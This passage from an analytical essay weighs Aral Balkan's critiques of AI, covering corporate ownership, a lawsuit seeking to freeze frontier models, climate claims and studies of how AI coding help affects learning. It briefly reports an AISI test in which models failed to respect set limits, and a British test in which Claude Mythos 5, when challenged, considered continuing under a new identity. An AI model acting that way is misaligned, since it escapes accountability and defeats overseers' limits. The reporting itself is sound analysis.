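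AISI (2026) calls this a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended and respect the limits people had set. Public ownership alone would not correct that. A university or a citizens' cooperative that trained a model by the same methods should expect the same fault.

A public owner might still handle the fault better, because it would have less reason to rush a model to market or hide bad news. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem and published its findings a week later. But it also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as the models improved, so public bodies make mistakes too.

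The openness that Balkan demanded in 2021 could make this risk worse. AISI could switch off the filters only because the developers trusted it as a testing partner. Anyone who can download and change a model can remove its safeguards, including people who want to use it to attack strangers. Outsiders could examine an open model for faults before anything went wrong, but they could not recall the copies afterwards.

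The tax half of his remedy might reduce the danger, since training the largest models is very expensive. Doctorow makes a related argument in Pluralistic, where he calls corporations "artificial lifeforms" that have already escaped human control. He suggests that once the public has defeated them, those trying to build superhuman AI may no longer have the means. If they still can, he promises to help Bengio fight it.

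Bengio has proposed something like Balkan's commons, though from the opposite starting point. His organisation, LawZero, wants an international consortium to produce AI as a "digital public good" that is open, auditable, transparent and safe. He fears manipulation and surveillance as well as the loss of control. But he lists safety as a separate requirement, whereas Balkan's 2023 answer covers only who owns and funds the technology.

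### The suit against five AI companies

Public Citizen, an American consumer group founded to fight corporate power, now also warns about the dangers of AI. After several incidents in security tests, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks that use AI. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Public Citizen accuses them of hypocrisy for fighting safeguards all the while. The group told Common Dreams, in *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, that "Silicon Valley is the problem". Balkan could have written that, but he accuses the companies of hype, whereas Public Citizen thinks the danger is real and that the companies are making it worse.

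On 12 November 2026 it joined the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They argue under California's unfair competition law that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also warn of a permanent loss of control over AI.

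The plaintiffs use the companies' own words as evidence. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the complaint cites Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on AI's potential to destroy civilisation. Swenson recalls that Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four. Executives may have used such warnings as marketing, but the warnings now expose their companies to legal risk.

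Some American states are asking for narrower orders. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

Even a complete victory for Public Citizen would give Balkan only part of what he wanted. The order would bind five companies but let them keep ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It would not stop a government or a university from training the next model. That is a serious gap for anyone who fears losing control of AI, but Balkan might well welcome it.

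## What he says AI cannot do or teach, 2023–2025

Besides criticizing corporations' role in AI, Balkan argued between August 2023 and March 2025 that the technology can't help with the climate crisis, reproduce human intelligence or teach programmers what they would have learned by writing the code themselves. The climate claim has held up worst, while some experimental evidence now supports the claim about learning.

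### Autocorrect

On 26 August 2023, in the reply where he called corporations the scariest thing about AI, Balkan wrote that AI could help with the climate crisis no more than "the autocorrect on your phone" can. The comparison has some technical basis, because a phone's keyboard guesses the intended word from the typed letters and nearby words, and a language model is first trained to predict the next token.

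But a model can learn complex things from a simple training task. The best way to predict the last line of a worked sum is to do the sum. Developers then train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more probable. Because this rewards correct answers, the model can learn methods that nobody wrote down for it.

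*"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, or "blow up", under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents turned the method into a complete proof.

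METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) gives a figure of about an hour for March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them in software.

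None of this addresses climate change, so the climate claim needs a separate test. An AI weather model, trained on decades of past weather, uses the current state of the atmosphere to compute the state some hours ahead, then repeats the step on its own output until the forecast covers the coming days. Bi and colleagues at Huawei published such a model, Pangu-Weather, in *Nature* seven weeks before Balkan's post, and it beat the leading physics-based system on the variables they tested. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its conventional one. The Centre reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

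Better storm warnings save lives in a warmer world, but they don't reduce emissions, and Balkan may have meant only that. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that they would use more than twice as much by 2030. Much of that electricity isn't used for AI. The agency also thought that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, though it saw no momentum that would make this happen. Balkan could fairly answer that governments already know how to burn less coal and lack the will to do it, but that argument is about politics and applies to solar panels as much as to AI.

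### Fake Intelligence

Balkan made a more serious argument in a thread on 4 December 2023. The thread opens with an unsigned definition of "Fake Intelligence". The definition is very probably his, because his signed post directly below it continues the argument without addressing anyone. According to the definition, people try to simulate intelligence by feeding huge amounts of dubious information to algorithms. The result approximates human behaviour, but norms that serve corporate profit replace the things that normally restrain people, such as family, community, reputation and ethics.

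In the signed post, he says that human intelligence is social and that our "ephemeral biological reality", presumably the fact that we have bodies and die, shapes our behaviour. He adds that what we reject defines us as much as what we take in. He therefore concludes that a mere summary of everything people have produced "cannot emulate the human condition".

"Emulate" could mean two things. If it means producing what a person would produce, the claim is about ability and looks weak, because nobody had written a proof of the Navier–Stokes result for the agents to summarise. If it means living as people do, the proof is no evidence either way. A model that has never lost a parent can write a good letter of condolence. Someone who accepts every result from OpenAI and METR can still believe that grief, shame and growing old matter to human intelligence, and that a model has none of them.

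Balkan stated his criterion well before these results and didn't tie it to any task. So in the thread he isn't guilty of what researchers call the AI effect, which is deciding that a task never required real intelligence as soon as a machine can do it, though defenders of AI often accuse its critics of this. But a criterion tied to no task also makes his claim hard to test. He doesn't say what a machine would have to do to prove him wrong, or why an intelligence unlike ours would have to be fake, when aircraft fly without emulating birds.

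His list of missing restraints is easier to test and holds up better. A person caught submitting malicious code to a software project loses the trust of people whose opinion may matter to them for years. When someone publicly challenged Claude Mythos 5 in the British test of July 2026, it considered continuing under a new identity. Reputation is a weak restraint on an agent that can create another account. But many people with families and reputations also write malicious code, and the profit motive doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did.

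A user who replied to the thread worried that more and more people were using language models to write their presentations, and doubted that anyone would attend a conference knowing that an AI had written the talks. The user imagined AI systems giving the talks while other AI systems took notes. This objection fits Balkan's argument better than the autocorrect comparison does, because it would still apply if the talks were excellent. People go to hear a speaker partly to meet someone who has done the work and can answer for it.

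### The lump of clay

In a post on 14 March 2025, tagged "#AI" and "#VibeCoding", Balkan compared coding to slowly working a lump of clay. Vibe coding, then a new term, means describing a program in plain language and accepting whatever code an AI writes. Balkan argued that people know least about what they are making just before they start, when they only think they know what they want. As they work the material, they learn its limits and their idea of the thing gradually changes. He added that design often fails because someone has solved the wrong problem well. A person who skips the process, he argued, gets a "simulacrum" of what they first thought they wanted, like something out of a vending machine.

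Many readers, including a musician and a maker of independent games, recognised this from their own work. A user called alfonsomunozpomer objected that programmers often add a library, a package of other people's code, without reading it, perhaps because they have heard it is good or looked at how many people download it. The user saw no reason to treat generated code differently if the part isn't critical and is easy to replace.

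Balkan apparently answered that any library worth using comes from people who have spent a long time on the problem, and who test the library vigorously and maintain it. He said none of that was true of generated code, and compared using it to installing the first search result on npm, the main directory of JavaScript packages. On reflection, he thought even that would probably give better code, since npm's search favours higher-quality packages.

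The clay post is about what the maker learns, which this reply does not address. A programmer who installs an excellent library learns nothing about how to write one, so if skipping the work were always a loss, using a library would be a loss too. Balkan defends libraries because they are good, but that gives him no grounds to object to generated code that is equally good.

His doubts about quality were reasonable in March 2025, but AI can now provide some of the assurance he found missing. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it had found. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof can cover every input up to a set size. Such proofs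 used to take years of expert work. However, they cover only the properties someone chose to state, so a verified library can still solve the wrong problem.

Someone else, or possibly the same user, then described a more careful way of working. Sometimes Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote the tests and the user wrote the program, and sometimes they swapped. The user read everything Copilot produced, and had just saved time by having it rewrite some documentation and draft a few database queries. In another reply, listed under the hashtag *#vibecoding*, a programmer with fifty years' experience agreed with Balkan about the pleasure of the process but pointed out that much of programming is boilerplate, the routine code that every project needs. Writing the same setup code repeatedly rarely helps people discover what they want to make.

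### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Several experiments published in 2026 measured what people know about code after an AI has helped them write it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks. Each participant solved one alone and one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in the participant's two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them. The participants didn't know beforehand that they would have to do this.

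| Code | Planted errors found | Average time per error | Finds credited to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds | 59.3% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 60 seconds | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds | Not applicable |

Balkan's claim that people "know nothing" about what comes out of the vending machine did not hold for these participants, who knew a good deal about the code, though less than when they had written it themselves. The chatbot saved them about ten minutes of programming time, and they spent only half a minute longer looking for errors afterwards, so it was well worth using on tasks this small. Several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the program. One said, "That's a problem for my future self," and admitted to having stopped as soon as the tests passed. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot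 without engaging much with the task understood significantly less.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the act of making, because both of their groups had AI. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with modified rules and a five-by-five board. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only general help and snippets of up to five lines, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group produced more accurate games in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code, which is conventionally considered a large effect.

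All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started from more complete games. Once Balepur and colleagues allowed for that, the advantage reversed. Students still preferred the agent, even though they reported understanding their code less well.

Students also remember less of the work they do with ChatGPT. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, studied 55 undergraduates who solved three introductory C problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code, against 69% for the search group. But on ten questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored lower, with 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. The groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users seem to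 have taken in less to begin with. They regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% in the search group.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI become better programmers, which is a different question from whether they remember a particular program. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers worked with a Python library that was new to them. Those with AI help did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. But *It's Complicated* (2026) describes an earlier study of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, in which a code generator improved their work during practice but made no significant difference to their overall scores, either immediately afterwards or a week later. A study of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

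*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI help improved more slowly, except those who had reached elite contests. Perhaps the best programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising. The data can't rule out that people who were already struggling turned to AI.

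The design of the tool matters too. In the preregistered trial reported in *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 learners used either a plain assistant, an AI acting as a teacher, or an environment that put the same model inside a workbench for writing, running and debugging code. The workbench group learned most, regardless of how much they knew at the start. AI can therefore teach programming if it leaves some of the work to the learner.

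These experiments don't test Balkan's main point. He said that people discover what they want to make by making it, but participants in the coding experiments received a finished specification. The closest evidence comes from a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), in which developers reported that when they programmed with AI, they had less deep focus, had less control over design, and lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. A proper test would give people a vague problem of their own and see whether those who used an agent changed their minds less often about what to build. They might change their minds more often, because a rough version that takes five minutes to produce is easy to discard.

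### A vending machine owned by the public

In 2021 Balkan accepted free and open AI as ethical if people owned it personally or in common. His definition of Fake Intelligence is consistent with that position because he blames corporate norms, which a public owner could replace. His other arguments apply no matter who owns the AI. Apertus, the Swiss public model, lacks a childhood and a body, just as ChatGPT does. A student who runs Apertus on her own laptop and has it write her homework meets most of his 2021 conditions, but she still misses what she would have learned by doing the work herself.

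In *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, the programmer who writes as Glyph takes this thought to its conclusion by imagining a coding model with ethically sourced training data, willing users, low emissions and real gains in efficiency. He asks whether he would use it if it were free "in all senses of the word", and answers that he absolutely would not. He objects to the work itself, so a change of owner would not resolve his objection. He loves reviewing other people's code because they learn from his comments and he learns from them, whereas an AI agent keeps making the same mistakes.

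Balkan's positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a tool can be ethical to own and still be bad for the person who uses it. But in 2018 he said that we would get smarter about ourselves if AI stayed on our own devices, and the clay post gives a reason to doubt this, because people who own the tool and keep their data can still leave the thinking to it. He could reply that he meant AI that analyses people's own data for them, rather than AI that makes things in their place, though he is not known to have drawn that distinction.

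Ownership might still matter indirectly. A company that sells finished tasks has little reason to make its customers write their own code, while a public university could build a tool that requires it. But the university would have to persuade people to use the tool, and the students in the web-game experiment preferred the agent that taught them less.

His objection also conflicts with his aims for the Small Web, where he wants the brain surgeon in his example to have her own site without learning how servers work. If she wants a small program for that site, an AI could write one that runs on her own server and sends no data to anyone else. She would learn almost nothing about programming, which she never set out to learn, but she would own the program.
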